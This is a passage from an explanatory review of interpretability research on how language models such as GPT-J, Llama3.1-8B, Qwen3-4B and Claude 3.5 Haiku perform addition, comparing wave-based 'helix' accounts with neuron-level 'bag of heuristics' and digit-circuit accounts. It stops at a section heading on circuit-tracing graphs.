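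A model specially trained to add may not add the way a general-purpose model does, although Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which had no such training. Their results are mainly about representation, with some evidence on location. They explain what each kind of wave contributes to the answer, 108, but not how the model turns the waves for 15 and 93 into the waves for 108.

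### The number helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes the fullest case for a single algorithm. It studies three models without training them further: GPT-J, the similar-sized Pythia-6.9B, and Llama3.1-8B, a successor to Llama3-8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

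The first step was to see how GPT-J represents a single number. After the first layer, the main direction in which the residual stream varies from 0 to 99 is close to a straight line in the number. On top of that, a Fourier transform shows strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because that wave was large and partly because we count in tens. They call the result a helix, since a line combined with one circle makes a spiral. Their version has one line and four circles:

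h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the residual stream at the token for the number a, and C is a matrix that gives each of the nine terms its own direction in that stream. One term, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number, so the "circle" of period 2 is two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. The other eight terms therefore have to represent the 4,096 numbers that GPT-J keeps at each token.

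The claim is that the models add by applying the Clock algorithm to this helix. For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Consequence for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

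The algorithm still needs the line to distinguish 95 from 195, because both numbers lie at the same point on all four circles. It has no carrying step. On the circle of period 10, adding 9 to 6 goes past 0 and stops at 5, and the angle on the circle of period 100 already includes the extra ten.

The line alone would be enough for addition if it were perfectly precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's codes for 0 to 99 and adding numbers along it. The fit was close (R² = 0.997), but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. They suggest that the circles protect against such errors. Neighbouring answers are 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, but 36° apart on the circle of period 10 and 180° apart on the circle of period 2.

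GPT-J's mistakes fit this view. Suppose a model scores each answer by adding the cosines from the four circles with equal weight. The right answer, 95, then scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score 1.1, but 85 and 105 score 3.8, because they match 95 on every circle except the largest. Errors of ten should therefore be the most likely. GPT-J's wrong answers were 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent.

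Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's errors of −10 to the last stage, where waves of period 10 dominate the logits and a slight downward slope favours smaller answers. They found that these errors were not significantly more common in sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, the only sums in which forgetting to carry would make the answer 10 too low.

### Replacing the real state with the helix

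To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the formula's output into the model. For example, they might run the model on "20 + 59 =", replace the stream at the first number with the helix for 36, and measure how far the logit of 95 rises. For comparison, they inserted the real stream for 36, and a version that keeps only its first nine principal components, the directions in which the stream varies most. If the helix is the right description, it should do better than these nine directions, which are found without any theory about numbers.

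They did this for six tasks. The table gives the rise in the logit at the best layer.

| Task | Real stream | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix clearly outperforms the other methods and comes close to the real stream. The four circles without the line reach 6.83 for addition, so they account for most of the helix's effect. The win on a modulo 2 means little, because no method moved the logit by much more than 1.

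The helix is outperformed on the last three tasks. It recovers only two thirds of the effect even in the equation, where the model just has to return the number it was given. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's representations of numbers probably have further structure that the helix misses and that the model uses for other tasks.

For addition, their checks make it unlikely that the helix works only because its formula is flexible enough to fit anything. When they fitted the helix on 80 per cent of the numbers and tested it by patching in the other 20 per cent, it still beat the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the stream did about as much damage as removing the whole stream at that token.

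### From two helices to one

The remaining question is how the model gets from the helices for 36 and 59 to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose four stages for GPT-J, which has 28 layers:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at the number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum.
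4. MLP layers 19 to 27, with help from a few late heads, read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The evidence for the second stage is that patching just 20 of the 448 attention heads together had 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly copied the two numbers, five sent the finished answer helix to the logits, and four did some of both. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the 20 heads' outputs with the helices expected from these roles, almost 80 per cent of the 20 heads' effect remained.

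MLP layers mattered more than attention heads, and 11 of them accounted for 95 per cent of the total MLP effect. From layer 14 to 18, the helix of the sum described the MLP outputs increasingly well, and those outputs acted mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of the effect went directly to the logits. This is consistent with layers 14 to 18 building the answer and later layers reading it out.

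Kantamneni and Tegmark then went down to single neurons. They estimated each neuron's importance, kept the top 4,587, about 1 per cent, and set the rest to their averages. GPT-J still solved 80 per cent of the sums. The input to each of these neurons turned out to be periodic in a, in b and in a + b. So they described it with a formula containing a straight line and four waves for each of the three quantities:

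N(a, b) = sum over t = a, b and a + b of [ cₜ · t + sum over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 of c · cos(2π(t − d)/T) ]

The constants c and d differ for every wave, so the formula describes each neuron with 27 constants instead of 10,000 values, one for each sum. When the researchers replaced the top neurons' real values with the formula's, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance. That much compression for a moderate loss is probably the best single argument that something orderly happens in these layers.

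But the formula takes a + b as an input. It describes how a neuron responds to the sum once it exists, and does not explain how earlier neurons computed it from a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this gap. They suspect that the MLP layers use trigonometric identities, as in the Clock algorithm, but could not isolate that computation in the model.

The gap matters because the Clock algorithm consists of this step. If a model stores numbers as helices, we would expect any method that gets the sum right to produce a helix for 95 at the last token. The Pizza algorithm, for example, also produces circles for the sum. The results for GPT-J therefore cover location and representation in detail. On the third level, they outline a procedure whose central step is a conjecture, and they do not cover the fourth level, the weights.

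Llama3.1-8B fits the account less well, although it is the best of the three at adding. The helix worked as a description of its number tokens, but at the last token the helix of the sum affected the answer less than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the reason may be Llama's gated MLP layers, which could allow other algorithms, but they did not pursue the idea. In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron takes one weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a fixed curve. In a gated layer, each neuron takes two weighted sums, passes one through the curve, and multiplies the result by the other. This makes the explanation slightly odd, because the Clock algorithm needs products and a gated neuron can form them directly.

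### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to filling the gap, and it uses Llama3.1-8B itself. The researchers asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" alongside plain sums. They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. Llama arranges the months in a circle, so it might instead have gone half-way round that circle.

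To establish this, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream along which swapping values between two prompts changes the answer in a predicted way. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month or the number of months separately. After it, they could no longer do this cleanly, but could swap the result. When they moved the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across such swaps, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases and never gave a month.

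Next, they looked in layer 18 for neurons whose output vectors lie largely along the directions that carry the result. Only 28 qualified for plain addition, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Setting these 28 to zero cut Llama's accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. Most of the new errors in the second case were in sums of two large numbers.

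The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group fires periodically as the sum grows, and writes to the circle with the same period. In questions about the time of day, for example, one neuron of period 5 multiplies two factors. The first responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, as in "six hours after 15:00", so a large product indicates that the sum also leaves a remainder of 1.

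No single neuron contains the whole answer, even for its own circle. For "four hours after 18:00", Feucht and colleagues plotted the output vectors of all the neurons with a given period, each scaled by the neuron's value. The sum of these vectors pointed at the angle for 22. Yip and colleagues found something similar in Pizza networks, but they could derive the result as an integral, while the evidence in Llama consists of values measured on the prompts.

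This is the first result for a general-purpose model to partly reach the fourth level, since it identifies particular weights and shows what they read and write. It is still incomplete for 36 + 59. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each factor responds to a different input, but only in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In plain sums, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers, and nobody has given a formula for how they combine. Neurons with long periods are probably missing from the 28, which would explain the errors in large sums. When Feucht and colleagues steered the answer by changing only the circles, they had to make the change ten times the circles' natural size, so later layers may use other information too.

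Some of these neurons also look much like the small rules that the rival view proposes. One of the two neurons with a period of 2 fires for an even number plus an odd one, and the other fires only for two even numbers. When both neurons are set to zero, the model's probabilities spread to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

### The same waves in many models

An algorithm that works on waves is more plausible as a general account if all models represent numbers as waves. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They split each model's starting codes for numbers into waves and ranked them by strength. The top 63 frequencies were the same in all eight models. This slightly overstates the agreement, since they picked 63 as the largest cut-off with a perfect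 match, but codes for other pieces of text agreed much less.

They also built a probe that can describe numbers only as sums of sine waves. It recovered numbers from the middle of ordinary sentences, on subjects such as medicine and cooking, and was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on numbers that were not in its training data. The first and last layers were harder to read. A probe trained on all layers except one also worked almost perfectly on the missing layer, unless it was the first or last, so the form of a number stays much the same through most of the network.

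To test whether models also use this form, Štefánik and colleagues took multiplications and divisions that a model got wrong and shifted its activations towards the wave pattern of the right answer. At the best settings, this corrected up to 30 per cent of the multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of the division errors. Because the researchers chose the pattern using the right answer and inserted it in the upper layers, the experiment shows that the last layers can decode a number in this form, but not that the model calculates with it. All of this evidence concerns the second level, representation.

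### Models that write one digit at a time

In all these addition experiments, the answer was a single token. Many newer models split numbers into digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such models must do something extra to combine the digits.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, by giving it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so for each digit it has to predict the carry from columns it has not written yet.

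Wen and colleagues describe this anticipated carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the hundreds column has Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry makes the first digit of the answer 6.

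In the last layer, the model's activations form ten clusters, one for each digit it is about to write. Cases with the same column sum lie along a thread that passes through neighbouring clusters, and a case's place on the thread depends on its carry potential. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and σ the size of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

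P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Errors should therefore cluster where Φ is just above or below a whole number. The model's off-by-one errors did follow this pattern (R² = 0.80), with σ at about 0.05. At Φ = 1.51 an error is practically impossible, while at 1.95 its chance is about 16 per cent.

Interventions support the idea. Pushing an activation along a thread changed the digit, and cases near the border between two clusters needed a smaller push. Wen and colleagues also trained probes to read the column sum and Φ from the last layer, and used them to overrule digits that did not fit, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. The carry is evidently the weak point, because in a variant of the method, replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised the share to 96.0 per cent, while replacing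 the column sum with the true one gave only 90.5.

This compact account of how the model fails suggests a procedure in which the model adds the column, estimates the carry and rounds down. It is mainly evidence about the second level, because the measurements come from the last layer, after most of the computation is done. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the computation to particular components. Their account also differs from that of GPT-J, whose typical error had no clear connection with carrying, so if each of these models has one compact algorithm, the algorithms may differ.

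In the most recent study, *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (October 2026) make a stronger claim about what different calculations have in common. They gave Google's Gemma4-12B additions and subtractions, either as text or as pictures of the same expressions. The answer 52 might come from 17 + 35 in text or from 91 − 39 in a picture. In layer 43 of 48, they used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions for each of the four combinations of operation and format. Swapping the values along these directions between two problems made the model write the other problem's answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases.

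The directions differ between text and pictures. Substituting one set for the other, with the same operation, recovered 53.2 per cent of the effect. A single rotation and a change of scale raised this to 91.4 per cent, so the numbers have nearly the same arrangement in both, apart from orientation and scale.

Juan and colleagues also found that the model has the whole result before it writes the first digit. They separated the 22 directions into nine that determine the digit about to be written and 13 that the output step cannot read. They then took two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the values along the 13 directions. The model still wrote the same first digit, but in 77.6 per cent of cases its top choice for the next digit was the second digit of the other answer.

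This study, too, is about how a model represents numbers. A single algorithm could work on numbers in a common format, but the format isn't evidence that the model uses such an algorithm. The same format appeared when Gemma4 only had to repeat a number, which requires no calculation.

One of its side experiments counts against extending the helix to every model. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions by how closely they matched the circles and swapped only the top 11. This recovered about 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B and about 23 per cent in Gemma4. The comparison somewhat favours Llama, because 11 was most of its 16 directions but only half of Gemma4's 22. But a more direct test showed the same contrast. Gemma4's numbers also form circles, but setting the circles to a chosen number made that number the top answer in only about 5 per cent of attempts, which is close to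 chance, compared with 52 per cent in Llama.

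## The view that language models add with many small rules

The case for one algorithm rests mostly on how models represent numbers. Nikankin and colleagues looked at single neurons instead, and concluded that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large, unordered collection of simple rules, rather than a single coherent algorithm. In their account, no rule finds the answer alone, but together the rules usually favour the right answer. They think the model has memorised these rules rather than individual sums.

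The study tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J with no extra training. The prompts were short arithmetic questions, such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four operations. The numbers went up to 300, and every answer had to be a single token. Most of the detailed findings come from Llama3-8B.

### A neuron as a rule

A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output vector determines which tokens' logits it raises. Earlier research on ordinary text had found neurons that fire for a topic or phrase and raise the logits of plausible next words. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find similar neurons in arithmetic, which would fire for a numerical pattern and raise the logits of answers that fit it.

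To check this, they recorded each important neuron's value at the "=" token for all pairs of numbers and plotted the values as a map, with one number on each axis. For subtraction, neuron 12439 in layer 24 has high values in a diagonal band where the answer lies between 150 and 180. They then applied early decoding to the neurons' output vectors to see which tokens each vector raises, and this neuron's vector raises the numbers from 150 to 180. Some other examples:

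| Neuron | Operation | It fires when | Answers it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 9208 | Addition | The answer is between about 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Layer 29, no. 1647 | Subtraction | The answer is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Layer 30, no. 8806 | Subtraction | The two numbers are equal | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| Layer 16, no. 10226 | Addition | The numbers being added are small | 922, 169, 322, 258 |

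Nikankin and colleagues call the first three direct heuristics because they raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. The last is an indirect heuristic. It responds to the rough size of the numbers being added, which isn't enough to determine the answer, and the tokens whose scores it raises look random. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons often write information for later layers to use.

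They sorted the rules into a few types by looking at many of these maps. A rule can concern a range, a remainder (such as "leaves 2 when divided by 5") or a pattern of digits (such as "1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place"). Each can apply to one of the two numbers or to the answer. Another type covers cases where the two numbers are equal. There is also a type, used only for division, for neurons that raise a few unrelated answers such as 4, 5 and 7.

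### 226 − 68 as a vote

The process starts in the first MLP layer, which processes each number separately. One neuron there fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another fires for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then bring this information to the "=" token. Three heads do this for every operation. One copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

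Each of the three general heads seems to carry information about only one token. Nikankin and colleagues cut the connections through which the copied position could have received information from earlier positions, and the circuit worked as well as before. So the model first combines the two numbers at the last token, in the second half of the network, where the heuristic neurons are.

The problem 226 − 68 matches many rules at once. The first number is even, which activates some indirect neurons, and the answer is between 150 and 180, which activates neuron 12439. Each direct neuron that fires adds a little to the logits of its own answers. A simplified tally with four rules, each adding exactly one point, shows how this could single out 158. Real neurons add different amounts to different answers.

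| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Tens digit 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each rule also supports some wrong answers, but no wrong answer satisfies all four. The model does not need to carry out the rules in any particular order, and if one neuron fails to fire, the others may still be enough to produce the right answer.

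### From 14,000 neurons per layer to 200

The circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 contained whole MLP layers, so it could not show that a small number of rules produces the answers. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched neurons one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. For each operation, they kept the top 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5 per cent of each layer and 3,200 in total, and set the rest to their averages. Faithfulness remained high. The sets differ between operations, but any two share about 70 per cent of their neurons on average.

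These are the layers where a probe can read the answer. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a similar probe on the same model first passed 50 per cent accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92 per cent at layer 29. We would expect such a gradual rise if many neurons each contribute a little to the answer, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are a sensible unit of explanation, because a network can spread one feature over many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend the use of neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, about 200 neurons recovered nearly all of the model's performance, roughly the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed for the same result. In sums, they also found neurons whose influence on the answer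 depends on its tens digit. They list a dozen for a tens digit of 9, and the strongest has an average influence of only 2.4 per cent, which fits the idea of a vote. But automatic descriptions of these neurons, based on ordinary text, mention things like years and dates, so "the tens digit is 9" describes only what such a neuron does in sums.

### Matching neurons to rules

To classify 3,200 neurons per operation, Nikankin and colleagues needed an automatic test. For a given neuron and a given rule, it works like this:

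1. Take the neuron's value for every question. If the rule is direct, multiply the value by the amount that the neuron's output vector adds to the logit of the right answer.
2. Count the questions that satisfy the rule, and call this number k.
3. Take the k questions with the highest values from step 1.
4. If at least 60 per cent of them satisfy the rule, the neuron counts as implementing it.

A neuron can pass for several rules. By this test, 91 per cent of the top neurons implement at least one.

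The 60 per cent threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. About 9 per cent of all the subtractions have an answer between 150 and 180, so an unrelated neuron would score about 9 per cent on that rule. But half of all questions have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would score 50 per cent on that rule, and one with a slight preference for even numbers could pass. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and the program tried a long list of rules on each neuron, so the 91 per cent figure probably overstates how many neurons clearly follow a rule.

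The labels need support from interventions, and Nikankin and colleagues ran two kinds. In the first, they set all neurons of one rule to zero and tested the model on 100 questions that satisfy the rule and 100 that don't, all of which the model had answered correctly when the questions were sampled. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the matching questions and by less on the others. They attribute the remaining accuracy on the matching questions to neurons that don't fire for every question their rule covers, and to other rules that support each answer.

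The second experiment accounted for this overlap. For each question, the researchers found all the rules that apply to it, removed the neurons that fit those rules best, and checked whether the answer changed. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The effect also appeared in the other three models and was strongest in the two Llama models.

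The labels let someone predict which neurons the model needs for a given question. That is impressive, and the labels clearly capture something about when these neurons matter. But the test's result is partly built in, because the researchers used the right answer to select the rules, and a direct neuron passes the matching test by raising the right answers. If we remove the neurons that raise 158 when 158 is right, we should expect another answer to score higher. The experiment confirms that these neurons contribute much of the answer, but it doesn't show how they come to fire for the right questions.

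### Wrong answers match more rules

Llama3-8B gets 97 per cent of the additions right, 96 per cent of the subtractions, 92 per cent of the divisions and 84 per cent of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues see its errors as a sign that the model has no proper algorithm. If it uses a bag of rules, the obvious guess is that it fails when too few rules apply.

They compared 50 questions that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the ones it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average. They then added up what all the heuristic neurons contributed to the right answer's logit, based on how strongly each neuron fired and how much its vector raises that logit. The total was slightly higher for the questions answered correctly. They conclude that the model fails because the neurons promote the right answer too weakly, not because it lacks rules.

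This only weakly supports an explanation of the errors. The samples are small, the difference is slight and, more importantly, the model's answer depends on how the candidates' totals compare. If 158 gets 10 points and 168 gets 11, the model answers 168, which we can't predict from the total for 158 alone. A stronger test, which Nikankin and colleagues did not attempt, would predict the particular wrong answer from the rules, as Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to do for GPT-J's errors of ten.

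### The rules during training

A model might replace one method with another during training, as the small networks that learned modular addition did when they went from memorising to generalising. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. They examined versions at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the first at which they considered the model's arithmetic good, to the final step, 143,000.

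They found that the share of the final heuristic neurons already in place grew steadily from version to version. Earlier versions also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but the neurons that lasted until the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' contribution at each stage. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version.

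On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues say that this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely". It is evidence against a separate mechanism that works without these neurons, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm that uses them, because removing them would then do just as much damage.

Pythia is also an odd model for this argument, because its final version gets only 30 per cent of these additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions right. It gets 75 per cent of the divisions right, though the answer to half of them is 0. Nikankin and colleagues chose Pythia because its training history is public, but we can't learn much about how better models learned to add from one that never learned to add numbers up to 300 reliably.

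### What the rules leave unexplained

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types by looking for patterns that people recognise. The other 9 per cent of the neurons matter just as much to the answers, but their maps show no clear pattern. These neurons may follow rules that nobody has thought of. Or "rule" may be the wrong description altogether, and may fit the other 91 per cent only because people looked for rules.

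They also found the circuit and the important neurons using only questions that the model answered correctly. This matters little for addition in Llama3-8B, but GPT-J got only 23 per cent of these additions right. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used numbers below 100, it got 80.5 per cent right. The two accounts of GPT-J are therefore based on rather different sums, and the rule-based account comes from the minority that the model got right.

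A bigger gap concerns the rules about the answer. A neuron that fires when the answer is between 150 and 180 needs some information about the answer, and the rule doesn't explain where that comes from. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* shows how common such rules are. It applied the same classification to the neurons in Llama3-8B that matter for addition in digits, in code and in word problems. For sums in digits, the neurons received 2,304 labels, some of them more than one each. About 79 per cent of the labels were rules about the answer:

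| What the rule concerns | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Digit pattern in the answer | 808 |
| Remainder of the answer | 596 |
| Range of the answer | 387 |
| Exact value of the answer | 22 |
| One or both of the numbers being added | 491 |

The gap may be easy to fill for ranges. If the stream contains the rough size of both numbers, a neuron can give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, and so respond to large differences. A few of these neurons can mark out a range. Remainders are harder, because a weighted sum of sizes doesn't show whether the difference is a multiple of 8. Either earlier neurons have already computed this, or the neuron receives the numbers in a form that makes it easy to compute, such as waves, in which case the rule and wave explanations may be compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for GPT-J's neurons has the same gap.

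Even if we knew what makes every neuron fire, we would still need to explain why their combined outputs favour the right answer. For subtraction, the same output vectors have to rank the right answer above nearby numbers in about 45,000 questions. Yip and colleagues derived why the neurons' individual errors cancel in the Pizza networks, but nobody has offered a comparable derivation for the bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons, but they didn't test whether the model could still subtract if the neurons were replaced with idealised versions that follow the labelled rules exactly.

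A list of 3,200 neurons with their rules is shorter than a table of 45,000 subtractions, so it compresses the behaviour somewhat. But to predict an answer, we would also need the strength of every vote, and a list that included those strengths would not be much simpler than that part of the network. The account is strong on the first level of explanation and detailed on the fourth, since it shows what particular neurons write. On the third level, it describes the procedure as a vote but does not show that a vote among these rules would produce the model's answers.

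### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

The rules may be organized by digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models which read and write a number like 578 as a single token still work out each digit with a separate group of neurons.

They looked for these groups in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo 2 7B, using 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers. None of the questions involved carrying or borrowing. For each neuron and each digit position, they sorted the questions by the pair of digits in that position. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same class for the units, because both add 7 and 1. The neuron's score for that position, known as a Fisher score, is

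F = Σ n (m − M)² / Σ n v

Both sums run over all the digit pairs. For each pair, n is the number of questions, m is the neuron's average value and v is the variance of its values. M is the neuron's average value over all questions. A high score means that the neuron's value depends on the two digits in this position and on little else. All neurons that score above a threshold form the group, or circuit, for that position.

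The main experiment swaps one group's values between two questions. For example, the questions might be 123 + 456, which equals 579, and 123 + 562, which equals 685. If the groups are independent, moving only the units group's values from the second question into the first should change the first answer from 579 to 575. Moving only the tens group's values should give 589, and moving only the hundreds group's values should give 679. Baeumel and colleagues tried this on 200 pairs of additions in Llama3-8B, swapping values from layer 15 to layer 24. The middle columns show changes in probability in percentage points.

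| Group swapped | Original answer | Answer with only that digit changed | Other mixtures of the two answers | Anything else | Top answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | −78.9 | +30.9 | +18.2 | +29.8 | 51% |
| Tens | −57.3 | +22.8 | +8.4 | +26.1 | 33% |
| Hundreds | −77.0 | +45.6 | +6.7 | +24.8 | 68.5% |

In each row, the intended answer gains more than all the other mixtures together, which would be hard to explain if the model handled the number only as a whole. OLMo 2 gave similar results, with 44 to 54 per cent of the top answers changing as intended. In Llama3-70B, only 15 to 33.5 per cent changed as intended, except for the tens in subtraction, where 7.5 per cent did.

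The separation isn't clean, however. Between 25 and 30 points went to answers that don't combine the digits of the two originals, so the swap often just disrupted the calculation. The figures also come from the threshold that worked best for each group. On average, the three groups together contain 60.3 per cent of all MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama3-8B, whereas 1.5 per cent were enough for Nikankin and colleagues. This is partly because the methods differ, since a neuron can respond strongly to the units digits without having much effect on the answer. Even so, groups this large are far from a minimal description of how the model adds.

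Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons are fragments of the digit groups. In a small survey of the highest-scoring neurons, they found familiar rules in the digit groups where we would expect them. For example, a neuron in the units group responds to whether the answer is even, and one in the hundreds group fires for answers from 900 to 999. Some of Nikankin and colleagues' remainder rules would also fit, since the last digit alone determines the remainder after division by 5. Other rules would not fit because they depend on more than one digit. We need all three digits to know whether 158 is a multiple of 8, and both the hundreds and the tens to know whether an answer is in the range from 150 to 180.

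If the suggestion is right for most of the neurons, the bag of rules would be much more orderly. The model would need to handle only the 100 possible pairs of digits in each position, instead of tens of thousands of sums. The school method is short for the same reason. But the experiments don't show how a group gets from 7 and 1 to 8. It could use a small table of memorised results or a circle for each digit.

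The school method also needs carrying. Baeumel and colleagues tested for this by taking 347 + 231 = 578 and replacing the units group's values with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the group also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose most. The same happened with a carry from the tens to the hundreds. They infer that other parts of the model handle carrying. They may be right, but they had selected the groups using only sums without carries, so neurons that specialise in carrying had little chance of being included. If they are right, the groups alone would produce 85 for 36 + 59, and another part of the model, still unidentified, must add the missing ten.

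## Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published a trace of 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released the previous October. Haiku correctly adds any two numbers below 100. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to a range of tasks, including this sum. The trace follows one question from the numbers to the answer. It also includes a proposed intermediate step, missing from both the wave-based and rule-based accounts, that turns properties of the two numbers into properties of their sum.

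### A replacement for the MLP layers

A single neuron in Haiku often responds to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues instead worked with a second network, which they trained to imitate Haiku's MLP layers using far more units, only a few of which are active at any one time. They call these units features, and ideally each one responds to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

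This second network is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature values there, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Training sets the matrices E and D to reduce the squared difference between the imitation and the real output, with a penalty for active features. Without the penalty, thousands of features could be active at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons.

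The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average. Its normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs is 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues achieved a lower error of 11.5 per cent on an 18-layer research model. But when they replaced all of that model's MLP layers with the transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases.

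So the imitation is too inaccurate to study in place of the model, and they correct it separately for each prompt. They run Haiku on "calc: 36+59=", record the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, and add that difference back as a constant. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales the stream, at their values from this run. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt. The added constants guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the explanation.

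### From features to a graph

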